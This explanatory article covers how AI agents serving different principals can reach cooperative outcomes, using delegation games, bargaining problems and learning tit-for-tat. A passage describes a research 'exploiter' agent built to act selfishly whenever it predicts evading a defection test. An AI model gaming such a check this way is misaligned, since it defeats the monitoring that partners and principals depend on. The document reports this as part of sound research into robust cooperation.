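# How AI agents with different owners and different goals can settle on a cooperative outcome

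## Why is it hard for agents with different owners to agree on one outcome?

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal with some independence on behalf of its *principal*, the person, company or state that owns it. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) study agents that search, negotiate and make transactions for human principals in digital markets. When agents with different principals meet, they could often do something together that would leave both principals better off. Often they have several such options, and the principals disagree about which is best. Game theorists study how the agents can settle on one, using the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

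Companies already use software to negotiate. By 2023, Walmart International had automated negotiations over more than $7 billion of spending, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*. In *Project Deal* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic, agents represented both buyers and sellers. Anthropic gave each of 69 employees an agent and let the agents trade the employees' belongings for a week without human intervention. They closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran parallel versions of the market. The same broken folding bicycle went from the same seller to the same buyer for $65 in one version and $38 in another, where a weaker model represented the seller. Presumably both people preferred either price to no sale, but within that $27 range, any gain for the seller was an equal loss for the buyer.

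All the agents in Project Deal were versions of one model, Claude, so they had much of their training in common. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, consider a harder case, in which two companies train their negotiating agents separately and deploy them without any explicit coordination. Each agent then brings its own idea of a reasonable deal, and nothing in its training ensures that the other agent's idea is the same. Developers have started to work on this. Anthropic was consulting law firms in October 2026 about "negotiating norms" for agents whose users have conflicting interests, according to NDTV Profit's *Can AI Get You A Better Deal?*

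### Agents that serve their principals well and still fail together

Two agents can produce a bad result even when each does what its principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies situations in which each principal leaves every decision to an agent, and it distinguishes two kinds of failure. In a *control* failure, an agent does not act in line with its principal's preferences. In a *cooperation* failure, the agents do not work well together, which can happen even if each is faithful to its own principal.

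In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. The autobahn has a payoff of 6 and the beachfront road a payoff of 2, but congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 if both choose the autobahn and by 2 if both choose the beachfront road. In each cell below, car 1's payoff comes first.

| | Car 2: autobahn | Car 2: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
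| **Car 1: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Control fails if a car takes the autobahn although its passenger prefers the scenery, or if it cannot work out which road is better. Suppose instead that control is perfect, so each car's payoffs are also its passenger's. If car 2 takes the autobahn, car 1 gets 3 on the autobahn and 2 on the beachfront. If car 2 takes the beachfront, car 1 gets 6 on the autobahn and 0 on the beachfront. The autobahn is better for car 1 either way, and the same is true for car 2, so both take it and get 3 each. They would have averaged 4 if they had taken different roads.

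The loss can be far greater than this. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games with two agents and two actions each, almost all the possible value is lost even though both agents share their principals' preferences exactly and respond perfectly to each other. They measure the loss against the gap between two hypothetical extremes, one where every principal gets its best possible payoff and one where every principal gets its worst, and show that it can be arbitrarily close to the whole gap. Making each agent more loyal or more competent on its own does not prevent this loss.

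### The basic terms

A *payoff profile*, such as (6, 2), lists what each principal gets from one way the agents can jointly behave. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In the car game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both cars to take the autobahn.

The *Pareto frontier* is the set of outcomes in which no one can do better without someone else doing worse. It includes the profiles (6, 2) and (2, 6), as well as (4, 4), which the cars would average if a fair coin decided who got the autobahn. The equilibrium profile (3, 3) lies below the frontier because both cars would do better on average with the coin flip.

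The cars would not both follow the coin toss, at least if they meet only once. A car sent to the beachfront expects a payoff of 2 there, but could get 3 by joining the other car on the autobahn. The plan is therefore not a *correlated equilibrium*, which is a joint plan based on a shared signal, such as a coin toss, that each player does best to follow if the others do.

A player's *security value* is the most it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. Each car, for example, can guarantee itself 3 by taking the autobahn. The *disagreement point* is what each principal gets if no agreement is reached. If the bicycle isn't sold, the seller keeps a broken bicycle and the buyer keeps the money. The security value and the disagreement point are the same for the cars, but they can differ in other games.

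A *welfare function* is a formula that scores payoff profiles so that the highest-scoring one can be selected. The comparison of 3 with 4 above used one such formula, the average payoff.

### Social dilemmas, pure coordination and bargaining problems

Much of the research on cooperation between learning agents is about *social dilemmas*, where everyone does better if all cooperate but each agent has some reason not to. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here with the payoffs from *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (Baumann, 2022).

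| Prisoner's Dilemma | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Baumann calls a symmetric game with two actions a social dilemma if it meets two conditions. First, mutual cooperation must be better for each player than mutual defection, being exploited, or an even chance of exploiting or being exploited. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, these outcomes might give a player 3, 1, 0 and an average of 2. Second, players must have a reason to defect, which can be greed or fear. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Greed applies because exploiting a cooperator gives 4 instead of 3, and fear applies because defecting against a defector gives 1 instead of 0. The difficulty here comes entirely from incentives, since every player knows which action is cooperative.

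In *pure coordination* problems, the agents' incentives don't conflict, but the agents are unsure which action to take. For example, driving works if everyone keeps left or if everyone keeps right.

| Pure coordination | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Agents can fail to coordinate even when both matched outcomes are equilibria on the Pareto frontier and the principals do not care which one they get. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) describes an experiment with two copies of GPT-3.5, an early language model. Researchers trained one on American rules for making way for emergency vehicles (pull over to the right) and the other on Indian rules (pull over to the left). The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while untrained copies failed in 2 of 40. The training made the pair much worse even though each model had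 learned a good convention. The models are old and the test is small, but the failure came from the conflicting conventions rather than a lack of driving skill, so there is no reason to expect stronger models with the same rules to avoid it unless they could notice the conflict in time.

A *bargaining problem* is a game with several equilibria on the Pareto frontier that the principals rank differently. The agents face the same doubt about which action to take, but also a conflict of interest. In the traditional example, two people want to spend an evening together, but one prefers a Bach concert and the other a Stravinsky concert. Stastny and colleagues use an asymmetric version of this game, called asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, as their minimal example of how bargaining can fail.

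| Asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky | B | S |
|---|---|---|
| **B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The row principal is the one whose agent picks the row, and the column principal is the one whose agent picks the column. If both agents choose B, the row agent would drop from 4 to 0 by switching alone, and the column agent from 1 to 0. If both choose S, either would drop from 2 to 0 by switching alone. Both matched outcomes are therefore equilibria. Both are also on the frontier, because moving from B to S lowers the row principal's payoff by 2, and moving back lowers the column principal's by 1. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither agent can gain by cheating, because a mismatch gives both of them 0. The principals disagree only about which match to play.

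A game can be both a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. Chicken is a social dilemma in which agents defect from greed but not from fear. In Baumann's version, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. The equilibria without randomising are the two outcomes in which exactly one agent defects. Their payoffs, (4, 1) and (1, 4), are both on the frontier, so Chicken is also a bargaining problem.

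### Why a coin toss does not settle the matter

Unlike the cars, agents in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky can rely on a shared coin. Let it come up B with probability *p*, and let both agents play whatever it shows. The row principal expects 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) and the column principal *p* + 2(1 − *p*), so the payoff profile is

(2 + 2*p*, 2 − *p*).

An agent that ignores the coin while the other follows it causes a mismatch and gets 0, so following the coin is a correlated equilibrium for every *p* from 0 to 1. As *p* rises, the expected payoffs move along a straight line from (2, 2) to (4, 1), which is the whole Pareto frontier. A fair coin gives (3, 1.5). Everywhere on the line, raising the column principal's payoff by one unit lowers the row principal's by two.

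The coin replaces two candidates with infinitely many, one for each value of *p*, and someone still has to choose *p*. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) addresses the same difficulty for two travelling agents with several efficient joint plans. Among these plans, one agent can arrive sooner only if the other arrives later, and the two must agree on a probability distribution over the plans.

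The choice is much easier in a symmetric game. If the payoffs were instead (3, 2) for B and (2, 3) for S, a fair coin would give each principal 2.5 on average. Stastny and colleagues point out that if the agents can use a shared coin, this solution is selected by every *impartial* welfare function, meaning one whose score stays the same when the principals swap payoffs. Two companies that had never spoken might well both train their agents to expect it.

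Impartiality also rules out some outcomes in lopsided games. Stastny and colleagues describe a game whose equilibria pay (15, 10) and (1, 11). Both are on the frontier, since the second principal does slightly better in (1, 11). But swapping the principals' payoffs in (1, 11) gives (11, 1), which is worse for both than (15, 10). A formula that ignores who is who, and never prefers a profile that is worse for everyone, has to choose (15, 10). It would be fair to call a principal unreasonable for holding out for the 11.

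Swapping the payoffs doesn't settle the choice between B, which gives (4, 1), and S, which gives (2, 2). The swap turns (4, 1) into (1, 4), which is better than (2, 2) for one principal and worse for the other. Reasonable formulas therefore select different outcomes. Maximising the sum of payoffs selects B, maximising the smallest payoff selects S, and maximising the product selects a fair coin flip between them. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), choosing among the standard bargaining solutions means choosing an axiom, so better optimisation will not settle the choice. Principals who have built different but individually reasonable formulas into their agents are in *normative disagreement*.

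Making agents good at cooperating does not help much on its own. Sourbut and colleagues show that agents which share their principals' preferences exactly, and are perfectly capable both alone and together, are guaranteed to reach the principals' Pareto frontier, but not the point on it with the highest average payoff for the principals. An agent can rank all outcomes as its principal does but have payoffs on a different scale, and then the agents' total payoff weights the principals differently than an outside judge would.

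### How repetition multiplies the equilibria

Most agents that bargain will do so more than once. Repeated dealings make cooperation possible where a single meeting would rule it out, because an agent can punish bad behaviour later. But the same threat of punishment also supports many other arrangements, so repetition does not narrow down the possible outcomes.

The *folk theorem* makes this precise. Take any profile of average payoffs that the players could produce by some pattern of joint moves, and that gives each player more than its security value. If the players care enough about the future and can see what the others have done, some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game gives them that profile. In this equilibrium, the players follow the pattern that produces those averages. If one player departs from it, the other switches to moves that hold the first player down to its security value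 for long enough to cancel any gain from departing. Both can foresee this, so neither departs.

When the game is repeated, the two cars can do better than 3 each. Suppose car 1 has the autobahn to itself on a share *q* of days and car 2 has it on the rest, so their average payoffs are 2 + 4*q* and 6 − 4*q*. Both payoffs are above the security value of 3 when *q* is between a quarter and three quarters. Every division in that range can be an equilibrium, and all of them are on the frontier. The one-shot game had a single, poor equilibrium, but the repeated game has many, so the cars face a bargaining problem over which one to choose. In this game, at least, the symmetry suggests taking equal turns.

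In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, an agent that always chooses the same letter can be left with 0, so it needs to randomise to secure more. The row agent can guarantee its principal an expected 4/3 by playing B a third of the time, and the column agent can guarantee 2/3 by playing B two thirds of the time. These security values differ from the disagreement point, since both get 0 if they never match. The whole frontier, from (2, 2) to (4, 1), lies above (4/3, 2/3), so repeated play can sustain any outcome on it. Repeated play can also sustain wasteful outcomes, such as a cycle in which the agents match on B, then match on S, then deliberately mismatch. This cycle averages (2, 1), which is worse for both than choosing between B and S with a fair coin. It can still be an equilibrium for patient agents, because an agent that refused to mismatch in the third round would lose more from the resulting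 punishment than it gained.

Stastny and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a *norm*. A norm defines what counts as compliance, how to judge whether the other agent has deviated, and how to respond if it has. In the repeated game, one norm is "Always play B, and if the other agent plays S, keep playing B." Swapping B and S gives another. Either works as long as both agents follow the same one.

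### Half of an equilibrium guarantees nothing

Suppose one company has trained its row agent on the B norm and another has trained its column agent on the S norm. The row agent plays B, its part of the equilibrium worth (4, 1). The column agent plays S, its part of the equilibrium worth (2, 2). They get (0, 0) in every round, because under each norm the agent keeps playing the same action despite the mismatch. Either company could inspect its own agent and find nothing wrong. The agent plays its part of an equilibrium on the Pareto frontier, and it would have matched every time in tests against a copy trained the same way.

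AI had its most famous early successes in two-player zero-sum games such as chess and poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that an equilibrium strategy in these games guarantees a certain payoff even if the opponent departs from equilibrium, so designers can build a very strong player without considering who its opponent will be. Games with common interests lack this guarantee, because an equilibrium strategy is a good reply to one particular partner but may be a poor reply to others.

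An agent could play it safe by randomising as described above. This secures the row agent an expected payoff of 4/3 against any partner, which is less than the 2 its principal would get from the match it likes least. If both agents play safe, they mismatch in five rounds out of nine and get (4/3, 2/3) on average, giving up most of the gains they could have bargained over.

Modern agents can talk to each other, and the 186 deals in Project Deal came out of ordinary written conversation. Talking should solve most pure coordination problems, since an agent loses nothing by accepting the other's suggestion, although *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* makes an exception for decisions that must be made in a split second. In a bargaining problem, talking also lets each agent hold out. The row agent can announce that it will play B, the column agent can announce S, and whichever gives way gets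 a worse outcome for its principal. Baumann observes that the two sides may disagree about what is fair even if both know all the payoffs. In practice they often will not know them, because a principal may do better by concealing what it would accept.

The principals could avoid the clash by agreeing on one welfare function before they deploy their agents, which Stastny and colleagues regard as the best case. That would be enough in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky if the function picked out a single *p*. In a larger game, however, two pairs of strategies can tie for the highest score, so agents that agree completely about what is fair can still play strategies from different equilibria.

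## How would agents select the outcome with the greatest joint welfare?

Once the principals have agreed on a welfare function, each can deploy an agent that works towards the payoff profile with the highest score, and that punishes the other agent if it stops doing the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma shown earlier, the payoffs add up to 6 if both agents cooperate, 4 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Principals who had agreed on the utilitarian rule, which selects the largest sum, would deploy agents that cooperate and retaliate against defection. Each principal would stick to the plan even without caring about the other, because the punishment for leaving it outweighs the gain.

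In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, Clifton (2020) wants such an arrangement to guarantee that the payoffs are optimal according to a welfare function that all the principals accept, and that no principal can gain by deploying a differently designed agent, given what the others have deployed. The arrangement would then work like a self-enforcing contract. The principals could agree on a welfare function other than the sum, although standard learning methods handle the sum most easily.

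### Choosing a learning algorithm as a move in a game

Many agents will keep learning after deployment, so a principal chooses a *learning algorithm* for its agent rather than fixing the agent's behaviour directly. A learning algorithm turns the agent's experience so far into a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Towards cooperation in learning games* (Clifton and Riché, 2020) therefore distinguishes two games. The agents play the *base game*, such as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The principals play the *learning game*, in which they simultaneously submit learning algorithms and each receives the long-run average reward that its agent earns in the base game.

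Write σ₁ and σ₂ for the two algorithms and V₁(σ₁, σ₂) for the first principal's average reward. The pair is a *learning equilibrium* if it is a Nash equilibrium of the learning game, which means that for every alternative algorithm σ₁′,

V₁(σ₁′, σ₂) ≤ V₁(σ₁, σ₂),

and the same holds for the second principal. The pair is a *welfare-optimal learning equilibrium* if it also maximises the agreed welfare function *w*(σ₁, σ₂). With the utilitarian rule, *w* is V₁ + V₂.

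Other researchers have often aimed for algorithms that converge to a Nash equilibrium of the base game, which is a weaker requirement. In Chicken, for example, suppose both principals submit an algorithm that learns the best reply to whatever the other agent does. The agents might settle on (4, 1), the equilibrium of the base game in which only the first agent defects. But the principals' choice of algorithms is not an equilibrium, because the second principal would have done better to submit an agent that always defects. The first agent would then have learned to give way.

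### Approximate Markov tit-for-tat

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the classic way to enforce cooperation is *tit-for-tat*, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. This is hard to apply in environments where agents cooperate or defect through long sequences of moves, because no single action is labelled "cooperate". *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces a version for such environments, called *approximate Markov tit-for-tat*.

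Before deployment, the designers train two policies by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against a copy of itself. They train the cooperative policy by rewarding both copies with the sum of the two payoffs, and the defecting policy by rewarding each copy with only its own payoff.

After deployment, the agent starts with the cooperative policy. Whenever its partner makes a move that the cooperative policy would not have made, the agent simulates the rest of the game many times from both that move and the move it expected. It records the partner's average gain from the unexpected move as a *debit*. Once the sum of the debits crosses a threshold, the agent switches to the defecting policy for just long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, and then goes back to cooperating.

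Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this in two games. In Coins, two players move around a five-by-five grid collecting coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of its colour. In the other game, a version of the video game Pong, a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so the best joint plan is to keep hitting the ball gently back and forth. They ran each pairing of strategies 1,000 times. The table gives the results for Coins.

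| Strategy | Score against a copy | Loss to a defector, compared with defecting | Partner's gain from cooperating instead of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | 58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Grim trigger | 2 | 0 | −59 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | 16 | 33 |

Only approximate Markov tit-for-tat gave a partner an incentive to cooperate. The grim trigger strategy also begins by cooperating, but it defects forever once a partner's move differs from its own cooperative policy. In practice it behaved like a pure defector, because two cooperative agents rarely make exactly the same moves. Approximate Markov tit-for-tat avoids this problem by measuring how much the partner gained from a different move, since a harmless difference gains the partner nothing. In a further test, a selfish agent learned to cooperate when it trained against approximate Markov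 tit-for-tat, but learned to exploit an unconditional cooperator.

The method has two limits that matter for bargaining. First, Lerer and Peysakhovich assume that every cooperative policy works with every other and that all of them divide the total in the same way. They acknowledge that otherwise the agents also have to work out which way to cooperate, and they leave that problem open. Stastny and colleagues later replaced the sum with an arbitrary welfare function. This lets principals choose a division, but it only helps if they choose the same one. Second, the designers must finish training both policies before deployment.

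### Learning tit-for-tat

Clifton and Riché wanted agents that could enforce cooperation while still learning how to cooperate. This is harder, because early in training a clumsy cooperator can look much like a defector. An agent therefore has to judge whether its counterpart is *learning to cooperate*, and it sees only the counterpart's actions. Their solution, *learning tit-for-tat*, has each agent maintain four things as it plays:

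- A cooperative policy, which it trains on the sum of the two rewards.
- A punishment policy, which it trains on the negative of the counterpart's reward. The better this policy gets, the worse the counterpart does.
- A model of the counterpart as a cooperator. The agent assumes that the counterpart is also learning to maximise the sum, and that it explores by choosing somewhat at random, with better-looking actions more likely. The agent does not know how random the counterpart's early choices are, so it tries several values and keeps the one that best fits the actions it has seen.
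- An unrestricted model of the counterpart, which it trains simply to predict the counterpart's actions.

After each 20-move episode, the agent compares how well the two models predicted the counterpart's recent actions. Suppose the counterpart grabs a coin of the wrong colour, and the cooperative model assigned that move a probability of 0.05 while the unrestricted model assigned it 0.5. The difference in log probability is ln 0.05 − ln 0.5, or about −2.3, which counts as evidence of defection. If both models assigned the move the same probability, the difference would be zero.

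A few odd moves could produce a negative average by chance, so the agent uses a *bootstrap* test. It repeatedly draws random samples, with replacement, from its record of recent moves and computes the average difference for each sample. It then takes the value at a chosen quantile *q* of these averages and, for stability, averages it with the values from previous episodes. If the result is below zero, the agent concludes that the counterpart has defected. With *q* = 0.95, roughly 95% of the resampled averages must be negative before the agent acts, while lowering *q* to 0.55 reduces that share to little more than half and makes the agent much quicker to infer defection.

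After detecting a defection, the agent plays its punishment policy for one episode and then returns to cooperation. It also broadcasts that it is punishing, so the counterpart doesn't treat the punishment as a new defection and start a cycle of retaliation.

### How well it worked

Clifton and Riché ran learning tit-for-tat in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in the Coin Game (also called Coins), averaging the results over 10 runs. In each round of their Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect; if only one defects, it gets 0 and the other agent gets −3. Learning tit-for-tat reached the welfare-maximising payoffs in both games when paired with a copy of itself. Against an ordinary selfish learner, it punished effectively, but its own payoffs were also low.

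Clifton and Riché built a harder opponent, an "exploiter" designed to beat the test. It knew the value of *q*, ran the same test on its own behaviour, and acted selfishly whenever it predicted it would escape detection. It still ended up cooperating, presumably because it found few selfish moves that would have passed.

The exploiter did better over shorter periods. Clifton and Riché treated the choice of *q* as a game between two principals and measured average payoffs over 4,000 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some of the results are below, with the row agent's payoff first.

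| | Learning tit-for-tat, *q* = 0.55 | Learning tit-for-tat, *q* = 0.95 | Exploiter, *q* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Learning tit-for-tat, *q* = 0.55** | −1.28, −1.20 | −0.98, −1.38 | −0.91, −1.81 |
| **Learning tit-for-tat, *q* = 0.95** | −1.21, −1.06 | −1.11, −1.11 | −1.41, −0.98 |

Against the cautious agent (*q* = 0.95), the exploiter got −0.98, slightly better than constant mutual cooperation, and the cautious agent fell to −1.41. A quick accuser (*q* = 0.55) left the exploiter much worse off, but it also got −0.98 against an honest, cautious partner, which got only −1.38. This is probably because punishment in the Prisoner's Dilemma means defecting, which earns a high score against a partner that accepts the punishment. A principal may therefore benefit from an agent that is too quick to accuse. The standard errors are as large as 0.1, so the smaller differences in the table could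 be noise.

In the equilibrium of this game, the row principal usually chooses the cautious agent and the column principal usually chooses the quick accuser. Their average payoffs are −1.23 and −1.08, both far better than the −2 each would get from mutual defection. Over longer periods, every combination of agents converged to mutual cooperation.

These are small experiments with two agents, and the original version took a lot of tuning. Still, they show that agents can infer cooperation from actions alone. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier draft by Clifton and Riché, proves that such a design is an equilibrium, but it assumes that each agent can check directly whether the other is following the cooperative algorithm.

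That construction divides time into blocks. In each block, an agent first learns a policy and then plays it. It chooses the cooperative policy if the other agent cooperated throughout the previous block, and the punishment policy otherwise. The blocks must get longer so that the share of time spent learning shrinks toward zero. Clifton and Riché prove that the two algorithms then form a learning equilibrium and converge to a policy pair that is at least locally optimal, meaning that no small change to it would raise welfare.

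The proof needs a strong assumption called *ergodicity*. Roughly, the game's starting point and early events must stop mattering in the long run. An agent can then risk being betrayed once, because it has unlimited time to recover and retaliate. Clifton and Riché call this assumption unrealistic and consider it perhaps the most important obstacle to applying their framework to real agents. The assumption would fail, for example, if a single betrayal could put an agent's principal out of business.

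### Punishment-based methods since then

*Foolproof Cooperative Learning*, by Jacq, Perolat and colleagues (2020), is a related algorithm with a proof for repeated symmetric games. Symmetry removes the bargaining problem, because the players can maximise the total and rotate the roles so that everyone gets the same average. The paper also gives a simple formula for how much punishment is enough. Let V^c be a player's payoff from cooperating, V^d its payoff from defecting once, and V^r its payoff while the others retaliate. Defection doesn't pay if the number of retaliations is at least

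(V^d − V^c) / (V^c − V^r),

rounded up. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Clifton and Riché used, this is (0 + 1) / (−1 + 2) = 1. One retaliation leaves the defector with an average of (0 − 2) / 2 = −1, exactly what it would have got by cooperating. A second retaliation brings the average down to −1.33. This probably helps explain why Jacq and colleagues found that adding one retaliation to the minimum made the method noticeably more robust against selfish learners.

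Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) extended reciprocity to larger groups in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*. They trained reciprocating agents alongside selfish ones and found that the reciprocating agents could improve results for the whole group in games with up to five players.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studies how agents can punish each other without wasting effort. Agents can fine each other, but imposing a fine also lowers their own payoff. Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's actions would hurt it most. It then fines the more harmful actions more heavily, and fines less often if past fines have not reduced the bad behaviour.

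In one of their games, five agents each decide whether to pay 1 into a common pool. The pool triples and everyone gets an equal share, so a contributor gets back only 0.6 of its own payment and loses 0.4. If the other four agents each fine a non-contributor more than 0.1, contributing becomes the better choice. In the experiments, fines of 0.3 or more produced full cooperation at every cost of punishing tested. The method also did well in four more complex games with up to 12 agents. In the Coin Game, its agents learned to leave each other's coins alone faster than agents using any of seven rival methods. One of these was LOLA, in which an agent accounts for how its own learning will influence the other agent's learning. The LOLA agents never completely stopped taking each other's coins.

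Tang and colleagues note that they tested only simplified environments. A more basic limitation for bargaining is that the method treats anything that hurts the punishing agent as defection. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, each agent could treat the other's insistence on its own preferred letter as defection. Fining less when fines do not work saves money, but it also rewards an opponent that refuses to concede. The designers also set the fines themselves, choosing 1.1 points in the Coin Game, slightly more than the one point an agent gains by taking a coin. Agents with different owners would need a real way to impose such a penalty.

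Language-model agents can state their punishments in advance. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (2025) includes a generated plan for an agent in a game where players draw on a shared resource. The agent takes 6 to 8 units a turn and warns that if anyone takes more than 8, it will take 40 units every turn from then on. This strategy, called grim trigger, may deter a partner that reads the warning, but a single mistake would end cooperation for good. The limited punishments of learning tit-for-tat are meant to prevent this.

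### The exchange between Shah and Clifton

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the approach in the comments on *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*. He initially took it to mean that both principals want to maximise the welfare function. Clifton explained that the principals have different goals and that punishment keeps them to the arrangement. Shah then restated the proposal: the principals first agree on a welfare function that is fair to both, which also entitles each to punish departures from it. They then separately build agents that optimise the function and carry out the punishments.

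Shah objected that agreeing on a welfare function is already a rule of thumb rather than an optimal strategy, so he found it odd to then assume perfectly optimal agents. Clifton replied that he knew of no good notion of optimality that does not depend on what the other players do. There are many equilibria, so the players need a way to select one, and the welfare function does this in a way that each principal can accept. Another participant added that in an endlessly repeated game, almost any strategy, including this one, is optimal under some belief about the other player.

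Clifton seems right about this. A principal in asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky cannot work out its best strategy without knowing what the other agent will do, so telling it to "play optimally" doesn't help it choose. But Shah's practical worry still applies. He would rather start from the fact that an agent doesn't know who its partner is, because methods that rely on optimal behaviour may fail with the imperfect agents people actually build.

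Shah also doubted that an equilibrium optimising the function must exist. He pointed out that punishing someone does nothing for joint welfare, so he was unsure how an agent could both optimise welfare and punish. The usual answer is that in equilibrium the agents never carry out the threat of punishment, so welfare is as high as it would be without the threat. This works only if the agents can detect defection reliably. Under learning tit-for-tat, an agent that wrongly detects a defection will punish its counterpart.

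Shah is right that the equilibrium may not exist, even with perfect detection. Suppose that in every round, one agent can either keep something worth 1 to its own principal or give it to another principal, for whom it is worth 10. Giving it away every time maximises the sum, but the first agent can guarantee its principal 1 per round by keeping it. No equilibrium gives the first principal less than this guaranteed amount, its security value, so none reaches the maximum without some payment in return. Clifton and Riché's theorem excludes such cases by assuming that each principal does worse under punishment than under any welfare-maximising outcome. The principals could instead pick the equilibrium with the greatest joint welfare, but in this example the first agent would then keep everything. According to Jacq and colleagues, some classes of asymmetric games also have no learning equilibrium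 at all if the same algorithms have to work for every game in the class.

Even when an equilibrium exists, agents with the same welfare function can still clash if they maximize it in different ways. Clifton and Riché encountered this problem in the Coin Game, where there are often several equally short paths to a coin. If the counterpart took one path and the agent's cooperative model predicted another, the agent treated the counterpart as a defector, although both paths maximized joint welfare. They solved this in the later version by treating actions with nearly equal estimated value as equally good. Agents can also disagree about punishment. If one agent retaliates for ten rounds and the other considers anything beyond one round to be aggression, a single accident could start a long conflict between them, even though they share a welfare function.

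Clifton concluded that the principals need to coordinate on the agents themselves as well as on the function. Shah answered that principals who could do that might as well build one agent together. A single agent would remove the need for punishment, but Clifton was unsure how likely the principals were to build one. Another participant gave reasons to prefer many agents, including that no single failure would bring down the whole system and no single principal would hold all the power. Clifton also suggested that the principals could instead agree only on a bargaining procedure for the most dangerous encounters.

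### Why the agents need to know each other's rewards and see each other's actions

An agent must know both rewards to train on their sum. Learning tit-for-tat also needs the counterpart's reward to train its punishment policy, and approximate Markov tit-for-tat needs it to calculate how much the counterpart gained from a suspicious move. Clifton and Riché consider the assumption that agents know each other's rewards to be perhaps their most restrictive.

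Asking the principals to report their rewards gives them a reason to lie. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, the utilitarian rule selects B, which has a total reward of 5, over S, which has a total of 4. If the column principal claimed that S was worth 4 to it instead of its true value of 2, the reported total for S would be 6, and the rule would select S. The column principal would then get 2 instead of 1, and the row principal would get 2 instead of 4. Clifton and Riché suggest designing rules under which reporting honestly is in each principal's interest, or having agents infer each other's rewards from behaviour, but their algorithm does neither.

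Agents also need to agree on how to handle uncertainty. In Clifton's example, one agent threatens another, and the target doesn't know whether the threatener is committed to carrying out the threat. Suppose giving in would lower the target's payoff by 3 and the threatened harm would lower it by 10. The target should give in only if it thinks the chance that the threatener is committed is above 30%. If the threatener believes the target puts that chance at 50%, but the target actually puts it at 20%, a committed threatener makes the threat, the target refuses, and both suffer the worst outcome. If they shared an estimate, the threatener would make the threat only when the target would give in. Clifton calls the choice of these starting beliefs the *prior selection problem*, and agreeing on a welfare function does not solve it.

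An agent can punish a defection only if it detects it. An agent using learning tit-for-tat must see the whole situation and its counterpart's actions, and even then it has to guess the reasons behind them. The method's model of a cooperative agent also assumes a particular kind of learning algorithm, so it may mistake an equally cooperative agent with a different design for a defector. Jacq and colleagues mention earlier work in which an agent that cannot see its partner's actions judges them by its own rewards. A supplier's agent might do this by watching its profits, but it could not easily tell whether a drop came from a partner's cheating or just a bad month.

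## Can the welfare-maximising equilibrium be computed and reached?

Clifton and Riché, like Lerer and Peysakhovich before them, relied on training to find a policy that maximises the sum of payoffs. That worked in Coins, but in a larger game the principals may be unable to compute which equilibrium has the greatest joint welfare. Even if they know which one it is, their learning agents may settle on another.

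### Finding the best correlated equilibrium

Suppose a trusted *mediator* draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each agent its own part. The mediator's probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if neither agent can gain by disobeying, whatever it hears. In asymmetric Bach or Stravinsky, let *x*(BS) be the probability that the mediator tells the row agent B and the column agent S, and so on for the other three pairs. Principals who follow the utilitarian rule want to maximise

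5*x*(BB) + 4*x*(SS)

subject to four conditions:

- 4*x*(BB) ≥ 2*x*(BS), so the row agent obeys when told B.
- 2*x*(SS) ≥ 4*x*(SB), so the row agent obeys when told S.
- *x*(BB) ≥ 2*x*(SB), so the column agent obeys when told B.
- 2*x*(SS) ≥ *x*(BS), so the column agent obeys when told S.

The first condition compares the row agent's payoff from B, which is 4 if the column agent has also heard B, with the payoff it would get from S, which is 2 if the column agent has heard S. The probabilities must also be non-negative and add up to 1.

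This is a *linear program*, because the objective and all the conditions are weighted sums of the unknowns. Computers solve linear programs in *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. This one is small enough to solve by eye. The total can't exceed 5, and setting *x*(BB) to 1 reaches 5 and meets every condition. So the mediator should always recommend B, which gives (4, 1). If the principals wanted to maximise the smaller payoff instead, they could keep the same four conditions and change only the objective, and the answer would be S.

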